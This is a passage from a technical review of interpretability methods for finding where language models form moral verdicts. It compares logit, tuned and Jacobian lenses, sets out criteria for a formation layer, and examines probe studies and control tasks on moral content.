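Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt for which a model must work out an intermediate concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer. The tasks included two-step facts, arithmetic, rhymes and spelling mistakes. The Jacobian lens ranked the concept higher than the other lenses did on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last, and on two tasks it recovered almost nothing. The Jacobian lens needed as few as 10 passages to beat both alternatives.

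Interventions gave similar results, and they are better evidence than any readout that the model uses the information a lens finds. On the two-step facts, removing the state's component along the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the component along the other lenses' directions. Swapping one intermediate concept for another also changed the answer more often with the Jacobian lens, in all three models tested.

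The order was reversed for predicting the model's next word. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues see this as a strength, since they want to find intermediate steps. It is a limitation when reading a moral verdict, because a Jacobian-lens score of +1 in the middle of a model is a poor estimate of the score at the output.

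The lens also covers only a small part of the hidden state. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The team split the model's representation of each item into a part built from the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part made up only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another item's brought the new item into the model's top five words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. But word directions should do best on a task that involves naming a word. The paper also describes information that affects the output without showing up in the lens, such as the length of a line of text, which helps the model decide when to start a new one. A flat Jacobian-lens curve is therefore weak evidence that moral information is absent.

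All three lenses read concepts through single tokens, so a verdict word that is split into several tokens may appear only in part. For example, the Jacobian lens shows Sonnet 4.5's "blackmail" only as "black". The same problem would arise with a model that splits "impermissible" into several tokens.

### Two replications

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with mixed results. The replication used 25 passages, with new test sets because Qwen is weaker than Sonnet 4.5. The multilingual and spelling tasks replicated. Association scores were low, but the review counts that task as a success because the test accepted only one answer and related words still ranked high. Swapping concepts before the model named an item had a weak positive effect. The poetry and arithmetic tasks did not replicate, which the review attributes to possible experimenter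 error or the weaker model.

With the two-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept seemed to work, but swapping the *answer* worked better throughout. According to the review, the facts may have been too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that are closely related inside the model. A moral study could have the same problem, because "theft" and "wrong" may also be closely related. If swapping "theft" for "gift" changed the verdict, the swap might have acted directly on the answer words. The review recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

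On GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. The experiment that measured GPT-2's constant word bias also compared the two lenses on 60 prompts, by how highly each ranked the model's own next word. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The two nearly tied at the remaining layer, with median ranks of 221 and 220. Using 150 passages instead of 30 made no real difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved the Jacobian lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, so a few unusual positions had distorted the average, but the logit lens still did better.

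Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens loses at next-word prediction. It lost at predicting words up to five tokens ahead as well, by 8 to 9 nats on GPT-2 small, which is more of a problem because it should do well at that task. GPT-2 is a small, old model on which the logit lens works unusually well, and the experiment didn't test intermediate concepts. Still, the result shows that the Jacobian lens isn't always an improvement, so a moral study needs to test it on the model in question before relying on it.

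### What an average derivative can miss

A derivative describes the effect of small changes, and models don't always respond to larger changes in proportion. Suppose the toy model's later layer adds 2.4 whenever the first entry is above 1, and −2.4 whenever it is below −1. The verdict now depends entirely on the first entry. But when that entry is 3, a small change to it has no effect, so the derivative is 0 and a Jacobian computed there gives a reading of 0. The tuned lens gets this case right. Li and Janson note that gradients are local even when researchers average them over many inputs, and can misstate a component's importance in a strongly nonlinear model.

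Averaging can also cancel a real effect. If a model has one internal feature for wrongness, that feature should push towards "No" after "Is this acceptable?" and towards "Yes" after "Is this wrong?". If both questions were equally common in the text, the average effect on "Yes" minus "No" would be zero, even though the model uses the feature every time. The tuned lens has a similar problem because it uses one fixed affine map for each layer. Unfinished sentences to be completed with "justified" or "wrong" should suit both lenses better, because the link between the feature and the words stays the same.

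*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each one to reduce this loss. This could keep the two kinds of question in separate averages if they fall into different clusters.

The table compares the three lenses to a linear probe. An "early positive reading" means that the tool distinguishes a permissible act from an impermissible one in the expected direction well before the last layer.

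| Tool | What it is fitted to | What an early positive reading supports |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing; it reuses the model's final normalisation and unembedding | The state already differs along the direction of the answer words. Later layers may still cancel the difference. |
| Tuned lens | The model's own final word probabilities, usually on general text | The state allows a good guess at the final verdict. The model may not have computed the verdict yet, and may reach it from other information. |
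| Jacobian lens | Average derivatives of a late hidden state, on general text | The state differs along directions that, on average, make approving or condemning words more likely now or later. An intervention must show whether this holds for the prompt at hand. |
| Linear probe | Labels that researchers give to a set of moral examples | The state contains information that goes with the labels. The model may not use it or express it in the answer words. |

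## When does a verdict count as formed?

A lens gives one reading of the verdict gap for each layer. To turn these readings into a claim such as "the verdict forms at layer 20", researchers need a criterion for choosing one layer. Five criteria are common, and they can lead to different layers for the same readings.

The curve also needs a unit. One option is to divide the gap at each layer by the gap at the output, so that every curve ends at 1 and models can be compared. This ratio is unreliable when the final gap is tiny. If the final gap is 0.02, a stray reading of 0.005 in an early layer counts as a quarter of the verdict. Liga and colleagues leave out pairs with a final gap below 0.02, since the model has hardly any preference to locate in them.

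Raw units can mislead more seriously. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which studies how traits pass from one model to another through training, measured how far hidden states extend along a trait's direction. The raw value rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27, mostly because the hidden states grew longer. As a fraction of the state's length, it was 0.19 at layer 8, 0.33 at layer 14 and 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24. The trait therefore seems to build up until almost the last layer when measured in raw units, but levels off around the middle of the model when measured relative to the state's length.

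### Five criteria

The most lenient criterion counts a verdict as formed at the first layer where the gap exceeds a small threshold, such as 10% of its final value. This is meant to find where a verdict begins, but a small bias from the lens can also cross the threshold. Some researchers instead set a threshold on a probe's accuracy, which can be strict. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) counts a digit or a carry as clearly represented at a layer only when a probe gets about 100% of the test cases right. That suits arithmetic, where every label is certain, but people disagree about many moral labels, so a moral probe might never reach that accuracy.

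Another common choice is the first layer where the gap reaches half its final size. Liga and colleagues use it with activation patching, copying the final position's hidden state at one layer after another until the copy recovers half of the gap. This happened at a median relative depth of 0.67 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.53 when it did not. They also read the gap through the Jacobian lens in the eight smaller models, where the Llama and Qwen models reached the halfway point at a relative depth between 0.6 and 0.9. The Gemma models reached it late, one of them only at the output. The two methods' halfway points are not equivalent, because patching finds where the final position holds enough to move the answer halfway, while the lens finds where the hidden state points halfway towards the answer words.

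The layer of steepest rise is supposed to mark the moment of decision. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions with four options. They looked for the layer

ℓ* = the ℓ that maximises r̄(ℓ−1) − r̄(ℓ)

where r̄(ℓ) is the average rank, at layer ℓ, of the option that the model finally chooses. The answer was usually layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 32 of 40 in Granite-3.3-2B, and they interpret it as the point where the model commits to its answer.

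This interpretation fits some models better than others. On one set of commonsense questions, the average rank of Qwen3-4B's final choice fell from 2.42 to 1.01 at the steepest layer, so nearly every final choice already ranked first. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell only from 2.54 to 1.52. Because the lowest possible rank was 4, at least 17% of that model's final choices did not yet rank first. Even a curve that changes almost evenly has a steepest step, so finding one is not evidence of a sudden decision.

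Researchers who use probes usually report the layer where the classifier is most accurate. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the best layer for a truthfulness probe lay at 64 to 80% of the depth in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. Labels can become readable long before the layer where they are easiest to read. Liga and colleagues tested how well the Jacobian lens's scores for words such as "morality" separate moral phrases from phrases about manners, prudence and other norms. The separation score (0.5 is chance) passed 0.75 at 20 to 50% of the depth but peaked at 60 to 90%.

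The last criterion is the first layer after which the preferred answer no longer changes. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, write it for a single input as

s = min{ℓ : ŷ(k) = ŷ(L) for all k ≥ ℓ}

where ŷ(k) is the top answer at layer k and L is the last layer. Belrose and colleagues call a similar quantity *prediction depth*. They expected questions that Pythia 12B had learned late in training to need more layers, and with the tuned lens they found a positive correlation on all 11 tasks they report. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative on two of them. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The model, the questions and the criterion were the same, so the choice of lens alone decided whether late answers went with hard questions or easy ones.

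This criterion depends only on the preferred answer and ignores the gap between the two versions of a prompt. When a model is so biased towards "No" that it prefers "No" at every layer for both versions, the criterion puts formation at the first layer, even if the gap doesn't open until layer 25.

### A ten-layer example

The following numbers are invented. They show the verdict gap in a ten-layer model as a share of its final size, read through the logit lens and through a lens that translates the hidden state first, such as the tuned lens.

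| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Translated lens | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |

Three of the criteria can be applied directly to these curves:

| Criterion | Logit lens | Translated lens |
|---|---|---|
| First layer above 10% | 6 | 3 |
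| First layer at half | 8 | 6 |
| Steepest rise | 8 | 5 |

The same model and prompts give formation layers from 3 to 8, so two people who report layers 3 and 8 may not disagree about the model.

The effects of the lens and the threshold do not simply add. With the logit lens and the half criterion, the verdict counts as formed at layer 8. Changing only the lens moves this 2 layers earlier, as does changing only the threshold to 10%, but changing both moves it 5 layers earlier rather than 4. The number of layers by which a translated lens shifts the verdict therefore depends on the threshold, and a correction worked out for one threshold will be wrong for another.

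The layer with the steepest rise is also sensitive to small changes in the readings. The logit-lens curve rises by 0.25 at layer 8 and by 0.23 at layer 9. If the reading at layer 8 were 0.53 instead of 0.55, the steepest rise would move to layer 9, while the other two criteria would still give the same layers. Something similar may have happened in Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiments, where Llama's steepest rise was at layer 18 on three of the four question sets but at layer 23 on the fourth, where its accuracy rose least. After fine-tuning on similar questions, the steepest rise on that set was also at layer 18.

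The table leaves out the last-change criterion because it needs the scores of both versions, not just the gap. Suppose the final Yes-minus-No scores are +1 for the permissible act and −3 for the impermissible one, a gap of 4. At layer 8 the logit lens shows 55% of that gap, or 2.2. If the lens is biased towards "No" at this layer, the two scores might be −0.4 and −2.6. More than half of the gap has appeared, but the lens still scores "No" above "Yes" for both acts. If the first score turns positive at layer 9 and stays positive, the criterion gives layer 9 for the permissible act. It may give layer 1 for the impermissible act, whose score could have been negative from the start.

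### Plateaus, dips and averages

The best layer means little when a probe's accuracy barely changes from layer to layer. Suppose a probe scores 0.84, 0.85, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.85 at layers 5 to 9. The best layer is 7, but a slightly different sample of prompts could make it 5 or 9. Real curves can be this flat over half of a model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

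*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports each best layer along with the range of layers whose accuracy is within one standard deviation of the peak. For one probe, which predicts whether a small model will answer obscure questions correctly, this range covers nearly the whole network. Kazei states that this peak is "not a per-depth claim".

Picking the most accurate of many layers also inflates the reported accuracy, because the top score is partly due to chance. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer on two thirds of the test words and measuring accuracy on the rest. Reporting the peak instead would have added only 0.001 to 0.019 to the accuracy. This method corrects the accuracy, but when several layers score about the same, the choice among them is still arbitrary.

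Some curves fall before they recover. For example, an invented verdict curve might have values of 0.10, 0.30, 0.55, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60, 0.85 and 1 at layers 1 to 10. It first reaches half at layer 3, drops below half at layer 5 and stays above half only from layer 8. Reporting only the "first layer at half" would give layer 3 and hide the drop. *PatchLens* (2026) warns about the same problem with single words, since later layers may overwrite a word that ranks highest at layer 10.

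Such reversals are common enough to matter. Gong and colleagues followed the predictions of TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies rows of data tables, through 24 layers on 272 datasets. In 15.8% of cases, the model reached its final answer early, switched to another and then returned to it. *BlueGlass* (2025) found that the accuracy of probes on object-detection models dropped and then recovered. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), the tuned lens's probability of "yes" swung back and forth in the early and middle layers of three models that answer questions about images. The answer flipped more often when the researchers added noise to the image.

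None of these are moral verdicts, but Liga and colleagues also saw a late dip in moral verdicts. Most of that dip was a shift shared by both versions of a pair, so a dip in one version's score does not necessarily mean the verdict gap shrank.

An average over prompts can hide how the verdict changes in each one. If the verdicts on ten prompts each jump from 0 to 1 in a single step, the first at layer 1, the second at layer 2 and so on, the average rises by 0.1 per layer and reaches 0.5 at layer 5, although only one prompt's verdict changes there. The average would be the same if all ten verdicts rose by 0.1 at every layer, but that would suggest a slow build-up rather than a sudden decision at a depth that depends on the prompt.

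*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports the numbers needed to see how individual tokens produce such an average. In a 12-layer model, the share of tokens for which the tuned lens ranked the correct next word first rose from 3.5% before the first layer to 39.0% at the last. No more than 6.2% of tokens reached first rank for the first time at any one layer, so the fairly smooth curve is made up of many separate switches. These first-time shares add up to about 47%, so for at least 8% of tokens, the correct word ranked first at some layer but no longer ranked first at the last layer. Averages for moral verdicts could hide the same kinds of switches and losses, and only a formation layer for each pair of prompts would reveal them.

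### Reporting the whole curve

A plot of the whole curve shows any plateau or dip and lets readers apply whichever threshold they prefer. The plot also needs an interval that shows how much the curve depends on the particular prompts. Researchers usually compute this interval with the bootstrap. They draw as many prompts as the study used, at random and with repeats allowed, recompute the curve, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results at each layer form the interval.

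If the interval at layer 8 in the ten-layer example ran from 0.45 to 0.65, the data would not show whether the gap reaches half at layer 8 or layer 9. To compare two lenses, researchers should apply both to each redrawn set of prompts and record the difference between their formation layers. Otherwise, variation that affects both lenses equally makes the comparison look less certain than it is.

An interval at each layer does not show how reliable the choice of a best layer is. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, acknowledges this about its own intervals. Testing that choice requires repeating it in every resample and counting how often the same layer comes out best. The prompts also have to be different enough. *PRISM* resampled whole families of related scenarios, and for one of its probes, 3,491 of the 10,000 resamples contained only one of the two classes the probe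 had to tell apart. A moral study with hundreds of rewordings of five dilemmas would have a similar problem, because only five of its cases are independent.

### A contrast without moral content

Even a precise curve for moral verdicts cannshow that its timing has anything to do with morality. The verdict gap might open at layer 20 because the model starts preparing evaluative words there on any subject. To test this, researchers need pairs that call for the same answer words but involve no moral question.

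Liga and colleagues built such pairs, including one that contrasts inspecting the tent before a camping trip with forgetting to, a matter of prudence. With "morally" in the prompt, the final position recovered half of the gap at the same layer for moral and other normative pairs in 7 of 14 models, and within one layer in six more. Without the word, the layer was the same for both kinds of pairs in 11 models. Removing "morally" made a bigger difference than removing the moral content. Without the control pairs, readers might have mistaken the relative depth of 0.67 for the point where models compute moral verdicts.

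The control prompts have to match the moral prompts in everything except moral content. In an early comparison on Llama-3.2-1B, the attention heads had on average 2.25 times as much effect on moral pairs as on neutral pairs, but the neutral pairs ended in different phrases, such as "is typically", and had different answer words. The ratio was 1.03 when the control pairs were non-moral norms with the same ending and answer words as the moral pairs. A difference in formation layer between moral and control prompts could likewise come from the wording.

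Probes need a further control because they may only be detecting which words are in the prompt. Kazei compared his probes with classifiers given only the question's text and labels for its topic and expected difficulty. Using the hidden states improved predictions of whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. *From Behavior to Mechanism* retrained its probe on a small model that never produced the unusual responses under study. This probe still reached 0.72, so much of the large model's 0.866 may reflect the prompts themselves. If a classifier that only counts words does as well as a moral probe at layer 10, the probe's success shows only that the words are readable at that layer, and the verdict may form much later.

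## Moral content that trained classifiers can read

Probes can often detect moral information well before a model's last layer, and several papers find it in the middle layers. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) applied probes to English and Chinese text and found moral representations shared by both languages in the middle layers. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, cite *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* for a similar result.

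Whether the claim holds depends on the labels researchers use to train the probe. A probe may learn to separate sentences with moral words from neutral ones, sort acts by the kind of moral concern they raise, recognise an ethical theory in an argument, or predict whether an act is acceptable. Only the last comes close to a moral verdict. Even then, the labels usually come from the people who built the dataset, and the model's verdict may differ from theirs.

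### Moral words and moral meaning

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, separated the effect of single words from that of whole sentences. The experiments used OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer base model with public checkpoints from many points in its training. One probe had to distinguish the sentences in 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Another used 200 pairs without strongly moral words, such as lying to one's parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a younger brother. Both probes received the hidden states averaged over all tokens in the sentence.

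The single-word distinction became readable very early in training. The probe's accuracy, averaged over the 16 layers, was 0.76 after 1,000 steps, about 0.95 by step 4,000 and 0.96 at step 36,000. On the pairs that depend on several words, accuracy took about 5,000 steps to pass 0.70 and levelled off near 0.77.

More than three quarters of the probe's margin over chance on the single-word pairs can be achieved without context. A classifier given only the words in each sentence, without their order, scored 0.86 on those pairs and 0.63 on the others. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes for sentiment and grammar, and across all four datasets, the better the word-only classifier did, the earlier in training the probe succeeded. The order in which these distinctions emerge may therefore reflect how easily each can be detected from individual words.

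A transfer test gives better evidence that the model combines words. The 200 pairs fall into four types, depending on whether the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles make the difference. At the end of training, a probe trained on three types and tested on the fourth was right 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 59.8% for the word-only classifier. The training and test pairs share almost no contrasting words, so the probe could not have succeeded by memorising them.

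The classifier trained on hidden states could still have relied on how pleasant the words are. "Humiliate" and "hurt" are both negative, and a hidden state can carry that similarity from the first layer, while a word-only classifier cannot connect a new word to one it has seen. Some examples count against this explanation. In one pair, giving a loaf of bread to a "hungry" stranger is better than giving it to a "wealthy" one, although "hungry" is the less pleasant word, and transfer was at least 0.80 for every type. A baseline that used context-free word vectors would test the explanation directly.

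These results are the best support for the middle-layer claim in OLMo-2 1B. Once the several-word distinction had appeared, it was most readable at layers 8 to 10 for the rest of the 36,000 steps. In the fully trained model, the probe was most accurate at layer 7, at 0.858. But because the probe averages over all tokens, its accuracy does not show whether the information has reached the final position.

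### When every layer scores the same

The single-word probe's accuracy is high at nearly every layer, so it has almost no useful peak. This is called *saturation*. Once a probe classifies nearly all the examples correctly, its accuracy can no longer show whether one layer separates them more clearly than another.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore proposes a measure called *fragility*. After training a probe on normal hidden states, one adds random noise to the test states and finds the critical noise,

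σ*ₗ = the smallest σ at which the probe's accuracy on hₗ + ε falls below 0.6

where ε is noise with standard deviation σ in every entry of the hidden state. A low critical noise means a fragile distinction. The measure responds to how far apart the two classes lie and to whether the model stores the distinction in several directions at once.

The amount of noise a probe can tolerate also depends on the size of the hidden states. Suppose the two classes lie at +1 and −1 on a single axis. Noise with a standard deviation of about 3.9 lowers the accuracy of a probe on that axis to 60%. If a later layer multiplies everything by 8, the standard deviation must be about 32 to lower accuracy to 60%, although the classes are no easier to tell apart relative to the size of the states.

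Raw fragility cannot locate moral information in OLMo-2 1B's late layers, because the model's hidden states grow from the early to the late layers. At step 36,000, the average critical noise was 1.4 in the early layers, 3.0 in the middle layers and 10.0 in the late layers. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same typical size, the ratio between late and early layers fell from 7.1 to about 2. The remaining difference may come from differences in how the states vary rather than from a moral distinction that becomes more robust with depth.

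The measure is more useful for comparing models at the same layer. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of an early checkpoint on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy peaked at 0.74 to 0.75 in all three, but the copy trained on repeated statements was the most fragile. This effect is probably real but small. After a correction for scale, the difference in fragility was about a third as large, and its 95% interval in the comparison with the fables copy ran from 0.01 to 0.91.

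### Kinds of moral concern

Moral Foundations Theory, from moral psychology, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) split the 240 single-word pairs by these categories and trained a separate probe for each foundation. The probes again used averaged hidden states to separate moral sentences from matched neutral ones.

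In OLMo-2 1B, all six probes were well above chance at the first layer, and each reached 100% at some layer. No probe scored below 87.5% at any layer. The middle layers therefore have no special role by these scores, but the scores are imprecise. The test sets held at most 16 sentences each, and a probe that classified all 16 correctly could still have a true accuracy of 79%. Probes for sentiment, formality, grammar, tense, number and topic also reached 100%, so a perfect score is not specific to morality.

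The directions that the probes learned are more informative. In the middle layers, the six moral directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral probes, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The moral directions therefore share something, though Reblitz-Richardson notes that it could be emotional charge. The similarity hardly changed with depth. When the probes were retrained on resampled sentences, their directions were less stable in the first six layers than in later ones, which is a reason to distrust early directions even where accuracy is perfect.

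Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas in which two moral foundations conflict, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The probes separated these dilemmas from neutral sentences with an average peak accuracy of 94.2%. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension but not a judgment that resolves it. However, no probe was trained to predict which foundation should take priority, so the experiment cannot show whether the model also represents a resolution.

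Yu and colleagues compared moral violations with breaches of convention, a stricter contrast than moral against neutral text. For each of five moral foundations, they averaged the last-token hidden states for about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for about 200 scenarios about social norms. They then compared the resulting direction with the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each layer's score is the average cosine similarity between the moral direction and its ten closest features.

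This comparison covers only four of the paper's 14 models, at every fourth layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the score peaked at layer 19 in the base version and layer 15 in the instruction-tuned one. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores were high at layer 3, were lower from layers 7 to 15, and peaked at layer 23. In Qwen3-30B, they stayed low from layers 7 to 35 and rose sharply at layer 39.

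The Llama peaks fit the middle-layer claim, but the Qwen peaks do not. The shift between the two Llama versions is weak evidence that instruction tuning has an effect, because the shift is only one sampling step and the two versions used autoencoders trained on different text. A peak means only that the dictionary at that layer contains features close to the moral direction, and a probe might still read the distinction at other layers by combining many features.

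In the same paper, Yu and colleagues also projected the hidden states of Reddit posts onto the moral directions and measured how far posts about a moral foundation lay from non-moral ones, relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this separation grew steadily towards the last layers for four of the five foundations. So the choice of measure alone can change where moral content appears to be, from the middle of a model to its end.

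The separation was also modest, with the strongest base model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaging an AUC of 0.66 even at the best layers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral one, so 0.5 is chance level. The near-perfect scores on matched sentence pairs are therefore weak evidence that such directions work well on ordinary text.

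### Ethical theories in a chain of reasoning

The largest disagreement about depth is in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, whose probes did best in late layers of Llama-3.3-70B but in early layers of Qwen2.5-72B. Each model wrote out four steps of reasoning about a moral scenario, and the probe received the hidden state at the last token of each step. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled each step by dividing 100 points among five theories, such as Kantian ethics and utilitarianism, according to how much the step relied on them.

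The probe had to predict this division, so its error is a KL divergence, where lower is better. The baseline always predicted the average division for the given step.

| Model | Baseline | An early layer | Best layer | Layers within 0.005 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.159 | 0.146 (layer 6) | 0.123 (layer 63) | 26 of 81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.165 | 0.148 (layer 1) | 0.137 (layer 17) | 14 of 81 |

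The two models differ less than their best layers suggest. In Llama, layer 50 was practically as good as layer 63 (0.1241 against 0.1234). Both models also had some readable information in their early layers. Layer 1 of Qwen gave about 60% of layer 17's improvement over the baseline, and layer 6 of Llama gave more than a third of layer 63's.

Qwen's early peak is also uncertain because probe training failed at 23 late layers, from layer 57 onward. The error rose above 1 at these layers and reached 11.77 at one of them. The researchers attribute this to unstable optimisation and reasonably exclude those layers, but they therefore have not shown that Qwen's late layers are worse than layer 17. Qwen could still have a late peak like Llama's in the excluded layers.

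These probes detect the ethical framework a reasoning step uses, not the verdict. Two chains of reasoning can both rely on consequences and reach opposite answers, and a Kantian and a utilitarian can agree that an act is wrong. The probes also read text that the model has already written, so they may identify a step's framework from its vocabulary, such as mentions of duties or benefits.

### Labels closer to a verdict

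Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) come closest to reading the moral verdict in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. They used the ETHICS benchmark, whose five parts are named after ethical frameworks but contain yes/no judgments or choices between two scenarios. Each prompt ended with a question and the options A and B. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token, at every layer of six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

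Even within this dataset, the labels in the five parts mean different things. The commonsense labels record whether an act is morally acceptable, the justice labels whether a scenario is just, and the deontology labels whether an excuse or duty is reasonable. The virtue labels record whether a behaviour reflects a given character trait, which one can judge without approving or condemning anything. The utilitarian labels record which of two scenarios is preferable, based on how pleasant they are.

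Accuracy by layer differed between these tasks. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, virtue probes reached 95% and utilitarian probes 84%. The deontology probe peaked early, at layer 30, while the commonsense probe improved steadily with depth. In the base version of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, accuracy peaked around layer 17 for virtue and around layers 20 to 22 for commonsense, justice and deontology, then declined slightly. In the three models with about 7 billion parameters, accuracy levelled off at layers 18 to 22. The commonsense label is the closest to a verdict, and its results fit the middle-layer claim in Gemma but not in the largest Llama.

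Xu and colleagues also tested how well each probe transfers to the other four tasks. They report that transfer peaks at about 65% of the depth in every model. Their plots for Gemma show only four depths (1, 25, 65 and 94%), so Gemma's true peak could lie anywhere between 25 and 94%.

Probes trained on one moral task often did poorly on another. Deontology probes scored 0.67 on virtue, and commonsense probes scored 0.51 on justice, which is about chance. The team takes this as evidence against a single good/bad dimension. But each task also had its own wording and question, so the probes may have failed to transfer because they relied on the wording. For example, only the commonsense question contained "morally", a cue word whose effect Liga and colleagues separate from that of moral content.

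*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* studied six moral frameworks in 13 models. Each framework had its own direction, but the directions lay in a shared low-dimensional space, and one could substitute for another when the researchers intervened on the model. A probe can therefore distinguish two frameworks even if they affect the model's answer in similar ways.

Xu and colleagues also reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning, and found that the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with the original ones. When they pushed hidden states along the probes' directions, the models changed how often they chose A or B but did not give more accurate ethical answers. A probe that reads the state just before an answer letter may partly be reading which letter the model is about to choose. This is a particular risk in late layers, where the model prepares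 its output, and it could make the commonsense curve rise late for reasons unrelated to moral judgment.

The benchmark's verdict can also differ from the model's. On a different benchmark, Moral Stories, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* found that Qwen2.5-72B chose the action labelled as moral only 49.9% of the time. A probe could read the benchmark's labels from such a model with high accuracy even when the model itself chose the other action. To find the layer at which the model's own verdict can be read, researchers would have to train the probe on the model's answers and vary the answer words so that the probe cannot succeed by reading the answer letter.

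### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. In their *control task*, every word receives a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Love" might always be category 3 and "table" always category 7. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can only succeed by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

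selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe for parts of speech gets 97% right at two layers, but its accuracy on random labels is 93% at one layer and 75% at the other. Its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 0.04 at the first of these layers and 0.22 at the second, so the second gives much better evidence of grammatical information. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in ELMo, an older language model, where two layers differed little in accuracy but greatly in selectivity. The layer with the highest accuracy may therefore not have the highest selectivity.

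The method does not carry over easily to moral sentences. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that it suits properties of words and that its extension to sentences is less clear. A word recurs in many sentences, so a probe can memorise its label and reuse it in the test. A sentence about a particular act usually occurs only once. If every sentence got its own random label, even a powerful probe could not predict the labels of new sentences, and control accuracy would be near 50%.

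For pairs like "betrayed" and "greeted", one could train the probe with random labels for the verbs, then test it on new sentences containing the same verbs. If it did as well as with moral labels, its original success would show only that it can recognise verbs. Xu and colleagues chose not to use synthetic control tasks and relied on transfer between frameworks. Reblitz-Richardson used word-only classifiers and transfer between types of pair. The word-only classifier checks for reliance on vocabulary more directly, but it cannot detect a probe that exploits similarities between words.

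Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language and reward pure memorisation by giving each word one fixed label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probe was applied to a random model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe, so low selectivity at an early layer might partly mean that the layer preserves word identity well.

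Even high selectivity does not show that the model uses the information, and interventions that test this have given mixed results. Intervening with the directions that Xu and colleagues found did not improve moral answers. Adding the directions that Yu and colleagues found to the hidden state shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. These directions can therefore influence moral answers, though the unmodified model might reach its answers without using them.

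### How far the middle-layer claim holds

The table puts the main readings side by side.

| Study | What the labels separate | Hidden state | Where the reading is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson, single words | Sentences with a moral word from neutral ones | Average over tokens | High at nearly every layer |
| Reblitz-Richardson, several words | Better from worse versions of an act | Average over tokens | Layers 7 to 10 of 16 |
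| Yu and colleagues, autoencoder features | Moral violations from breaches of convention | Last token of the scenario | Layers 15 and 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B; early and late layers in Qwen |
| *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* | Mixtures of ethical theories | Last token of a reasoning step | Layer 63 of 81 in Llama; layer 17 of 81 in Qwen, with late layers untested |
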